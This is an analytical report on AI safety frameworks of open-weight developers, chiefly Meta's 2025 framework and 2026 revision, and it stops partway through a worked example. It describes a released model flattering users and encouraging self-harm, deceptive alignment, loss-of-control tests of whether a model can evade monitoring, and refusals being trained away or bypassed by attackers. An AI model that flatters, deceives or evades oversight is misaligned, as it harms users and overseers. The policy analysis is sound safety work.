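# Safety frameworks of developers that release model weights, such as Meta

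## What is a safety framework, and what changes when a model's weights are released?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does when a model has them. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023. Much of their content assumes that the model stays on the company's own computers and that customers use it over the internet. Some developers instead post the model itself for download, after which anyone can run it, change it and pass it on. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has done this with its Llama models and is the best-known large company to have combined this practice with a safety framework.

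### Weights, open and closed

Such a developer essentially posts a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the values that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Training is the process of finding good values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, which makes publishing it both appealing and worrying.

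A model has open weights if its developer has published them for download, whether or not the licence or the training data is also open. People often call such models "open source", but that term implies more than published weights. Llama, for instance, comes with a restrictive licence and without its training code, so most specialists don't call it open source. A model is closed if people can use it only through its developer's products or programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

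Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might teach it a language that large companies neglect. Some developers that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it on their own machines and under their own rules. When the weights are open, people can fine-tune the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

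Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of its subject. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, produced the document jointly.

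### The common form of a framework

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had introduced the concept two years earlier. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most follow a similar sequence. OpenAI's then-current rules on biological and chemical weapons are an example.

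The developer starts by naming a danger and the path by which a model could bring it about, such as someone with only basic training making a known biological or chemical weapon with the model's help. The developer then sets a risk threshold, a level of assessed danger that triggers specified measures. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it gives such novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. This threshold is based on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have. A model that merely repeats a textbook provides little uplift.

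The developer then tests the model. It may compare the model's answers to expert-written questions with those of specialists, or run trials that measure how much the model helps novices. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards, either within the model or around it, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next level, Critical, it requires safeguards during development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such promises as if-then commitments. Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar structure, with moderate, high and critical thresholds.

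METR's counts show that companies make some commitments more readily than others. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capability during testing. This gap is worse for open-weight models than for closed ones, because some of the people who download a model will try hard to get more out of it than its developer did. Eleven policies promise to guard the weights against theft, which protects a model only until the company releases its weights.

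Few of the thresholds are figures that an outsider could check. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, so the last step usually depends on the company's own judgement.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Many of these documents follow from a promise made at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The main provisions on thresholds and deployment are in paragraphs II to IV.

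Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, and monitors how close its models come to them. The company should seek input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it arrived at the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under paragraph III, it explains how safeguards will keep risk within those thresholds. Under paragraph IV, it further develops and deploys a model only if it assesses that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguards can achieve that, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

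Nothing in the text deals with open weights as such. It brings up weights twice, both times to ask for the protection of "unreleased" ones. Yet at least four of the sixteen were already in the business of publishing theirs:

- Meta
- Mistral AI, a French company
- the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi
- Zhipu, the Chinese company that now goes by Z.AI

OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two of the four promoted openness in the UK government's press release on the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Meta's Nick Clegg pointed to the launch of Llama 3 and to safety tools for developers who use it, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute repeated its commitment to open-sourcing its language models. Neither of them said there how a company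 would honour paragraph IV once people have downloaded the weights.

Taken literally, paragraph IV demands more of developers that publish weights than of closed developers. A closed developer can judge that risk will stay below the threshold partly because it can intervene later to keep it there. A developer that publishes weights has to make the same judgement about copies it will never see, including versions that other people have altered.

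Coverage was also incomplete. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four additional signatories in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important Chinese publishers of open weights, are on neither list. Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu signed but were missing from METR's twelve in December 2025, well after the deadline, and METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists all three among the signatories yet to publish a framework. Z.AI's later document with Concordia AI partly fills this gap, although it is written as recommendations to developers in general.

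### Which safeguards survive the release

The difficulty of the judgement in paragraph IV depends on which of a developer's safeguards still work after the weights are released. Closed developers rely heavily on system safeguards, meaning filters, monitors and access controls that run alongside the model and are not part of its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why most of these fail for open weights, and Tse and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. The table compares the main system safeguards.

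| Safeguard | With a closed model | Does it survive the release of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them on every exchange | Only for users who choose to keep them |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who gets access and can shut out a misuser | No. A downloaded copy needs no account |
| Usage logs | The developer can search for patterns of abuse | No. Private copies send nothing back |
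| Rate limits | The developer caps how much one customer can ask | No. The user's own hardware sets the limit |
| Patches | One update reaches all users | In part. Users may ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or restore an older one | In part. Ending downloads slows the spread, but copies remain |

Filters are more useful than the table might suggest. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a reasonable case for doing so. The filter prevents some accidental harm, deters unsophisticated misusers and gives companies that build on the model a starting point, although anyone who wants to remove it can.

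Bans and rate limits don't work once weights are released, so the main remaining obstacle to misuse is the substantial computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune the largest open models. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the added misuse risk at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced groups. But developers shouldn't rely on this obstacle because, as Tse and colleagues also note, a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for people with far less skill to download.

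Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases that show how releasing weights removes a developer's ability to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. A few months later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and when Casper and colleagues wrote, it had more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual misusers. Determined misusers can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

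Closed models are also insecure. Attackers still get past their safeguards at a high rate, and fine-tuning services have let customers override the safeguards of models whose weights never left the developer's servers. But a developer that keeps its model closed can respond when it notices an attack, unlike one that has released its weights.

Every copy of the weights includes the safeguards the developer built into them, above all the refusals it trained into the model. Further training can weaken those refusals, sometimes even when the person doing it means no harm. Researchers are looking for built-in safeguards that last longer, with mixed results so far.

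### Why developers publish weights anyway

Few specialists in the risks of open weights want to end the practice, because its benefits are substantial. Outsiders can examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of how it behaves. Some research into the inner workings of models is impossible through an API, and DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to study. Organisations can run a model on their own machines, so sensitive records never go to a third party. Smaller companies and poorer countries can build on models they could not have afforded to train. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists the decentralisation of power as a benefit, since open weights leave fewer decisions about AI to a few firms.

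The size of these benefits is less clear. Özcan and colleagues note that studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models are scarce, so they rely on figures for open science and open-source software, which are suggestive at best. Outside inspection is also limited, because nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. Still, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the question in 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It also recommended building the capacity to monitor them and respond as their capabilities grow, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts.

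The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk, but it says this only about models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite the same passage but omit this condition. It should be included because developers use safety frameworks to determine which models meet it, and the tests can be wrong.

### A decision without a second chance

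If a test result for a closed model is wrong, harm can build up until someone notices, but the company can then limit it by tightening a filter, banning accounts or withdrawing the model. Frameworks rely on this ability. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison specify when or how often the company will test, and the usual schedule includes testing after deployment, which is useful only if the developer can still act on the results. With open weights, the harm can continue for as long as the model is worth misusing.

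Safety frameworks rely on noticing and correcting mistakes, but a developer cannot take back released weights, even under a framework written for open weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and the developer suspends the release of a model in the red zone. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, they turn to "ecosystem-level responses", which depend on hosting sites, the companies running the model and society at large.

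## What did Meta promise in its Frontier AI Framework of 2025?

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit that was the deadline for the Seoul commitments. The company promised to hold back any model that gave significant help towards a cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe, and to stop developing any model that would make such a catastrophe possible unless safeguards could reduce the risk. In the same document, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. It put this more strongly in the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), where it wrote that "Open sourcing AI is not optional".

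### Version 1.1 and an unannounced edit

The copy of the framework in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is labelled "Version 1.1" and dated 3 February 2025, but in it Meta calls the document its first iteration. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 rewrite, has one entry for that day, "Initial version", and no others until April 2026. The log doesn't show whether or how version 1.1 differed from an earlier 1.0.

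*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed edits to safety frameworks, found that Meta later replaced the 1.1 file with another under the same version number. The study labels the replacement 28 March 2025. Most of the edits were to spelling and phrasing, but one affected which models the framework covers. The February text applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and Meta cut "match or". The glossary had used the narrower definition from the start, so Meta may only have been making the text consistent. The edit still meant that a model that only matched the best on the market fell outside the framework.

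### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta based its framework on the harms it wanted to prevent, which it called an outcomes-led approach. Most biosafety thresholds in AI frameworks are based on capabilities, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Under a capability threshold, the developer names something a model might be able to do and acts when tests show that it can. Meta argued that people can use advanced AI capabilities for good or ill, and that judging a model by a particular capability alone could overstate the risk. It also expected the outcomes it wanted to prevent to change more slowly than the technology.

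The method has five steps, shown here with one of Meta's own examples:

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill.
2. With outside experts where needed, it maps how that could happen and describes a threat scenario, an essential part of the path. In this case, a small group of such people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work consistently.
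3. It lists the enabling capabilities a model would need for the scenario, such as reproducing complete laboratory protocols and interpreting scientific data.
4. It tests for those capabilities. If the model falls short, training continues and Meta keeps watching. If the model has all of them to a sufficient degree, Meta tests whether it would actually enable the scenario.
5. It assigns the model to a risk threshold, which determines what happens next.

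Meta also compares the model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to judge what to expect and where to test more deeply. The deeper tests can include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group. METR didn't count Meta among the nine companies whose policies say when or how often they will test. Meta did say that it runs initial evaluations on a first checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, and typically repeats evaluations as the model nears or completes training.

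Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that step four requires all the capabilities to be present, so a model that helped with just one important step could be missed. The objection is partly fair. Such a model wouldn't trigger the test for the critical threshold, but the comparison with similar models could still prompt an uplift study, which Meta meant to use to distinguish high risk from moderate.

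### Six outcomes and four conditions

Meta put six catastrophic outcomes in scope. Three are cyber risks:

- an automated attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish
- automated discovery and exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
- widespread economic damage from fraud and scams run at scale

The other three are chemical and biological:

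- the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people
- the development by highly skilled people of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities

The scenarios behind the cyber outcomes are demanding; the one on software flaws, for example, concerns vulnerabilities that would take expert teams an average of a month or more to find. Meta withheld the full list of steps and enabling capabilities for each scenario, saying it wanted to better understand how to balance transparency and security.

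To get onto the list, a risk had to meet four conditions:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using existing tools.
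- Instantaneous or irremediable: the impact is immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The first condition excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to simulate, and the last excludes harms that build slowly while people can still respond. For scams, the "net new" condition depends largely on cost and scale. Criminals already run scams, so the new element would be a model that handles the whole operation for much less than black market prices.

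### Stop, do not release, release

The thresholds come with these conditions and measures:

| Threshold | Condition | Decision | Access and security | Further measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Pause, reduce the risk to moderate if possible, and look for other barriers to the outcome |
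| High | The model provides significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to execute it | Do not release | A core research team, with protection against theft | Apply safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release strategy | Depend on test results and the release strategy |

Under its "do not release" rule for high-risk models, Meta was to apply safeguards until the risk was moderate. It could then release the model, because it based the decision on residual risk, as judged by Meta itself after the safeguards were in place.

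This rule is reasonable for a closed model, but whether it is reasonable for open weights depends on which safeguards Meta counts. Meta's examples of safeguards were fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening with blocking by location, and staged release. Only the fine-tuning is part of every copy of the weights, and others can undo it with more training. But Meta did promise to assess whether risk would stay within the thresholds under the intended type of release. Under a careful reading of that promise, a filter that downloaders can switch off would count for little.

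Meta could also move a model down from the critical threshold to high. If a model seemed to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario and test the model again. A model that moved down to high would still need safeguards before release. But a barrier that exists at release may disappear later, when the weights are already public.

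Meta could also avoid having to "stop" by narrowing the proposed deployment context, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in his post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. This might be the right result for a developer of open weights, because a model too dangerous to publish could be safe enough as a closed product, and the framework would give Meta a reason to keep it closed.

### What a model must add to "uniquely enable" a threat

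Meta's glossary defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model meets the critical threshold if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model that helps attackers a great deal therefore doesn't meet this threshold if they could succeed without it. The high threshold requires only significant uplift, but Meta also measures that uplift against existing resources, which it defines to include textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

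Under Meta's definition of uplift, each release in a series could fall short of "significant" while the total help available to attackers kept growing. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and the internet, 40 can with the best models already available, and 45 can with Meta's new one. Meta's definition compares against existing models, so the new model's uplift is five, even though 35 more novices succeed than with textbooks and the internet alone. If the next model raises the figure to 50, its uplift is also five.

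Other companies used a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's policy, as METR quotes it, used "2023-level online resources". A rival's new model therefore makes Meta's thresholds harder to reach, but not those of companies with a fixed baseline. The effect is strongest at Meta's critical threshold, because once another available model can get attackers through a scenario, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it.

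This undermines part of the method. Meta reasoned that if its model didn't uniquely enable an essential step, that step was still a barrier to the catastrophe. But if the model isn't unique because another company's model already gets attackers past the same step, the step is no longer a barrier.

Meta also didn't specify whether "existing AI models" means models with their safeguards in place. A closed model that refuses dangerous requests is much less useful to an attacker than an equally capable open-weight model. Stein-Perlman took the comparison to depend on how the existing model is deployed. This interpretation is more sensible, and it would stop Meta from citing a rival's well-guarded model to justify an open release.

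The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model counts as unique if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon. The framework at least partly answers this. Meta describes outcomes by the type of actor and the cost, so a scenario about novices wouldn't be ruled out just because experts can already do the same thing.

Aidan O'Gara, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, worried that including cost would leave no models in the high category. O'Gara's reasoning was that any saving makes an attack possible on some budget that was previously too small, so any model that provides uplift would "uniquely enable" something and count as critical. This probably goes too far, because a model must also meet the conditions in Meta's scenarios to count as critical. A model that made one stage of a cyberattack cheaper, but couldn't automate the whole attack, would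 still fit the high threshold. But the scenarios require attacks to cost "significantly less" than black-market services, and Meta didn't say how much less.

### Who decided, and why there were no numbers

Meta's management decided these questions of degree. Research or product teams reviewed the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approved the release or asked for more testing or safeguards. Senior decision-makers also made the final decision on whether uplift was significant. Meta didn't say which executives these were until 2026. It would involve outside experts where it considered this appropriate, but the framework gave them no power to block a release.

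Meta set no numerical limits and explained why in footnotes. It considered the science of evaluation too weak to support definitive metrics for uplift, or a fixed set of scores showing when a model's enabling capabilities were sufficient, so experts would weigh the evidence instead. Meta also set no fixed list of tests, because it expected to develop new ones as models improved.

This reasoning has some merit, because a score that looks alarming on one test may mean little once better tests exist. But two other AI developers, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies, so Meta could have given outsiders something to check. A company can also estimate a probability without setting a threshold score. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that a company should put a number on its uncertainty even if the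 number is a guess. They found no process for doing so in any of the five frameworks they reviewed, including Meta's. Without a threshold score or a probability estimate, outsiders had little basis for disputing Meta's judgment of what counted as "significant".

For models below the critical threshold, Meta said it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release them. It admitted that benefits are hard to measure, since they emerge over different periods and people disagree about their importance. It gave no method for weighing them against risks, so this too was a matter of judgement. Its clearest example of considering benefits was choosing safeguards that address significant risks without destroying the benefits. The table rules out releasing a high-risk model until its risk is moderate. But high-risk models are also below the critical threshold, so the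 passage on benefits could suggest that large benefits might justify releasing one.

### What the framework provided for open releases

Meta distinguished three types of release. Closed deployment keeps a model inside the company or its products, limited release gives it to trusted partners, and full release makes it available externally for open research and development. The same thresholds apply to all three, but the planned type of release affects how Meta tests the model and which safeguards it uses.

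Meta's most useful promise for open weights was that its testers would account for the tools an attacker might add, as well as scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. They could also consider whether the attacker would have enough computing power, restricted materials or laboratory space. But Meta wrote of tools in the "current ecosystem", and people will combine published weights with tools that don't exist yet. Meta also didn't explicitly promise to fine-tune its own model for harmful ability before release, though such fine-tuning is one of the first things a capable misuser might try.

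Meta didn't add a safety margin to account for being unable to reverse an open release. It said it would observe models in use, might re-evaluate some of them under later versions of the framework, and would research better ways to monitor open models. It didn't say what it would do if a re-evaluation moved a published model from moderate to high risk. It argued that openness improves risk assessment because outsiders can test the model themselves, though most of them can do so only after the weights are released.

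### Loss of control and other omissions

The framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. According to METR's comparison of March 2025, Naver and xAI included loss of control, OpenAI included model autonomy, and Google DeepMind included deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Meta's framework also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, which many of the other policies covered.

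Meta mentioned deception as something that could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research as something that could strengthen a model's other capabilities, but it listed neither as a separate catastrophic risk. It defended its narrow list of catastrophic risks as a way to focus on the most urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks".

The method also largely excluded loss of control. Meta defined a threat scenario as a description of how a threat actor might use a model to achieve a catastrophic outcome. That definition did not cover harm a model caused without anyone intending it. Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026.

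## What did Meta change in its framework in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its 2025 framework with a second version (v2), renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A day later, Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the same standards cover open models, models behind a controlled API and closed models. Some thresholds are now easier for a model to reach, but the measures that follow have milder names. Meta also gave numbers for some of its tests, which it had declined to do in 2025, and promised to consider what people could do with a model by training it further.

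In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. It removed that statement in v2 without listing the change in the change log. Meta still describes sharing weights as a benefit, provided that this is consistent with the framework's processes.

### Old and new side by side

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: condition | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
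| Critical: decision | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Critical: access | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls |
| High: condition | The model provides significant uplift but does not enable anyone to execute a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| High: decision | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| High: access | A core research team | Heightened access controls |
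| Moderate: decision | "Release" | "Deploy" |
| Risk areas | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

Under Meta's definitions, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and, as before, uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". Suppose a criminal group can already break into hospital networks with another company's model, and Meta's new model would double the group's success rate. Meta's model isn't essential to the attacks, so it doesn't uniquely enable them, but it is plausibly a material factor. The new standard therefore gives Meta less room to discount a danger because a rival's model already exists.

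In 2025, the high threshold depended on "significant uplift", and only the critical threshold required a model to "uniquely enable" something. Meta wrote in the change log that "a material factor" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both thresholds, which is only partly accurate. At the high threshold it replaced "significant uplift", and the wording alone doesn't show which standard is easier to meet. The critical threshold became easier to reach in one respect, because a model can now qualify based on what it could do during development, such as while Meta is still training it or building software around it. If the danger comes from deployment, the model must still "uniquely enable" it.

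Meta also made several threat scenarios easier to meet. The 2025 scenario on network attacks required a model to completely automate an attack on a fully patched company network with state-of-the-art security. In v2, the model only has to contribute substantially to an attack on a network whose security is typical of its kind. The outcome about skilled actors and high-impact biological weapons now covers chemical weapons too. However, all three cyber outcomes are harder to meet in one respect, because they now require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

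The most useful change may be to the baseline for comparison. In 2025 Meta compared its models with everything already available, so a rival's new model could make Meta's thresholds harder to reach. Under v2 an outcome counts as new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The cyber scenarios similarly compare an attack's cost or speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. This should make it harder to dismiss a series of small improvements as harmless one at a time. But Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group can use existing AI models, so such a study would still measure only how far Meta's model was ahead of the others.

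### Did the rules change, or only the labels?

For models at the high threshold, Meta changed the label from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the rule changed less. Under the 2025 version, Meta was already meant to apply safeguards until the risk was moderate, and could then release the model. Under v2, it can deploy the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. The 2025 version was inconsistent, though, because Meta also wrote that if evaluations put a model at the high threshold, "we will not release the frontier AI externally". Meta dropped that sentence in v2, which would be a substantial retreat to anyone who took it as the real rule.

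Meta now requires better evidence that its safeguards work. It must define, implement and validate them before it deploys a high-risk model. In 2025 it promised to test the robustness of safeguards only for models it was *not* considering for external release. This may have been a drafting error, since outsiders have far more opportunity to attack released models. The promise in the 2026 framework covers models in general.

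However, Meta became vaguer about who may work with a dangerous model. It replaced references to a core research team and a small number of experts with "heightened access controls". It mentions strictly narrowing access to a critical model's weights, but doesn't specify who would have access.

The critical threshold changed more than the high one. Under the 2025 framework, Meta was to pause development while it investigated, and to resume only after identifying adequate safeguards. The table in v2 allows development to proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and Meta doesn't define "acceptable". The explanation below the table is stricter, saying Meta will continue only when it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. If Meta follows the explanation, work has to stop until then, much as in 2025,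 but if it follows the table, work can continue at whatever level of risk its executives accept.

"Stop" never meant stopping for good, so the new label is arguably more accurate. But employees can easily tell whether the company has kept a promise to pause, and would find it much harder to tell whether a risk is within acceptable levels.

Meta also dropped the procedure that had let it move a critical model down to high by finding another barrier to the catastrophe.

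### Loss of control

The Center for AI Policy had criticised the 2025 framework for covering only misuse when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend. In v2 Meta added loss of control, which it defines as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system with major real-world effects, and having no practical way to regain that ability. The framework concentrates on two failures that Meta considers measurable: being unable to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and being unable to monitor its behaviour afterwards.

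Meta starts by testing models on fairly simple tasks. For example, it checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can pursue a side task with a conflicting aim while still doing its main task well. A model that can do any of these things moves on to harder tests, such as whether it can bypass a monitoring system undetected. Meta considers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Its illustrative limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment.

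This approach fits open weights poorly. Meta writes that loss of control may be about equally likely under any type of deployment, but it can't monitor private copies of a model after publishing the weights. Only the people running those copies can, and Meta doesn't say how it would account for their monitoring or the lack of it.

### The cyber tests and their numbers

Meta gives the most detail on cyber risks. It first tests a model on simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player proves that an attack worked by finding a hidden string of text. Each challenge involves a single target with minimal defences. The score is pass@10, the probability that a model solves a challenge in at least one of ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower and doesn't need to test it on anything harder.

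A model can reach 75% without being reliable. If it has the same chance *p* of solving any challenge on a single attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model that always solves three-quarters of the challenges and never solves the rest would get the same score. A low threshold makes sense here because Meta uses these tests to rule out danger, and a false alarm leads only to further testing.

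If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back the deployment until it has run more realistic tests. These include:

- attacking a network of several machines with standard defences, from first access to the final objective
- automating any step of an attack that currently holds attackers back
- finding and exploiting high-impact flaws in a code base of realistic size

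Meta bases a final high rating on "reliable and consistent success" in difficult challenges, but its examples are looser than this phrase suggests. A model qualifies if it completes one corporate-scale network attack in ten attempts without triggering any alerts, or if it produces working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

The network example requires success from start to finish, which is strict because a model can be a material factor in an attack without carrying out all of it. Meta doesn't say whether automating a single bottleneck would be enough for a high rating. If Meta treats its examples as the actual threshold, "substantially contribute" will be closer to the old standard of end-to-end automation than the phrase suggests. For fraud and scams, Meta gives no figures and plans to set thresholds for each capability after studying what limits criminals today.

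The test conditions depend on how Meta plans to release the model. For internal use, it tests the base model. For its own products and APIs, it adds tools and scaffolding. For open weights, and for APIs that allow fine-tuning, it also fine-tunes the model to draw out more ability. The same model can therefore be high risk if its weights are released but moderate risk as a hosted service.

### What a refusal score shows about open weights

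Meta illustrates its safeguard requirement for biological risks with scores on BioTIER, which tests how a model responds to requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. A model above the moderate threshold would have to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against all the attacks in a "typical adversarial attack portfolio", meaning attempts to get around the refusals. Meta may raise the requirement if a model's capabilities or the type of deployment increases the risk.

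These are modest requirements even for a closed model. A model could meet them while answering one dangerous request in five, or three in five under attack. Attackers can also try again, but Meta doesn't mention repeated attempts when it measures refusals, though it gives the model ten attempts when it measures cyber ability. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of failing, five attempts would produce at least one answer about 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse the same question however often someone asks it. One answer is also far less than someone would need to build a weapon, and the operator of a hosted service can ban someone who keeps asking.

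With open weights, the score applies only to the copy that Meta tested, because people who download the model can train the refusals away. Meta may do the same in its own tests, fine-tuning models to be "helpful-only", or free of refusals, to measure their full ability. Retraining is also an expected use of open weights. Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark Open model in October 2026 with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the project behind a widely used toolkit for building AI models.

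Meta partly addresses this in v2 by matching the attackers it considers to the type of release. For closed deployments, it considers people who use the best available methods to get around refusals through an API. For open weights, it also considers people who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. A 40% refusal score would be impressive after determined retraining, but Meta doesn't say whether the "typical" attacks behind its 40% figure include retraining. It promises to list and justify the attacks in its preparedness reports, which are published accounts of a model's dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and release decision. Without that list, readers can infer little from the figure about an open release.

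A more informative addition is the worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model in harmful skills to estimate how capable misusers could make it. If Meta is considering an open release, it will train the model in the relevant domain to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss in 2025.

This test matters much more than the refusal score. If the retrained model still poses only moderate risk, Meta doesn't need refusals to justify publishing the model. If it poses high risk, refusals are unlikely to bring the risk back down, because other people can remove them.

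The result is still an estimate. Meta doesn't say how much data, computing power or expertise it will put into the training, and a well-funded group might get further than Meta does. As in 2025, Meta also accounts only for existing tools. It didn't set a lower capability threshold for open releases, which would have allowed for later tools.

### One model under both versions

A hypothetical model has a pass@10 of 85% in one category of simple cyber challenges. In the harder tests, it completes one attack on a corporate-scale network with standard defences and triggers no alerts, but it can't get into a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security. The model is high under v2 and would probably have been high in 2025 too, because it gives attackers significant uplift but can't carry out that year's more demanding scenario.

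Suppose Meta wants to offer the model as a hosted service. Under the 2025 framework, it would have restricted access to a core research team and added safeguards such as trained refusals, misuse filters and blocking by location. If a leadership team then judged the remaining risk to be moderate, Meta could have released the model, at least according to the framework's table.

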